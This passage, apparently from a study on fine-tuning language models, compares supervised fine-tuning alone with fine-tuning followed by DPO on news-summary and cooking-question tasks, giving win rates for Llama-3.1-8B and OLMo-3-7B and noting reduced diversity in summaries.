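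The same study compares SFT alone with SFT followed by DPO on fairly equal terms. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, wrote new responses for the target task. SFT used these as examples, and DPO used them as the chosen responses and the original human-written ones as the rejected responses. The table gives win rates on the target task.

| Target task | Model | SFT alone | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
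| News summaries | Llama-3.1-8B | 83.4% | 78.5% |
| News summaries | OLMo-3-7B | 70.5% | 72.3% |
| Cooking questions | Llama-3.1-8B | 76.0% | 75.5% |
| Cooking questions | OLMo-3-7B | 66.7% | 65.3% |

Adding DPO helped in only one of the four cases. However, the rejected responses here were not faulty, so the pairs contained no specific mistake for DPO to correct. DPO may help more in a repair, where the rejected responses show the fault. Training on the larger model's responses also made the summaries much less varied, and repeated summaries of the same article became almost identical in meaning.
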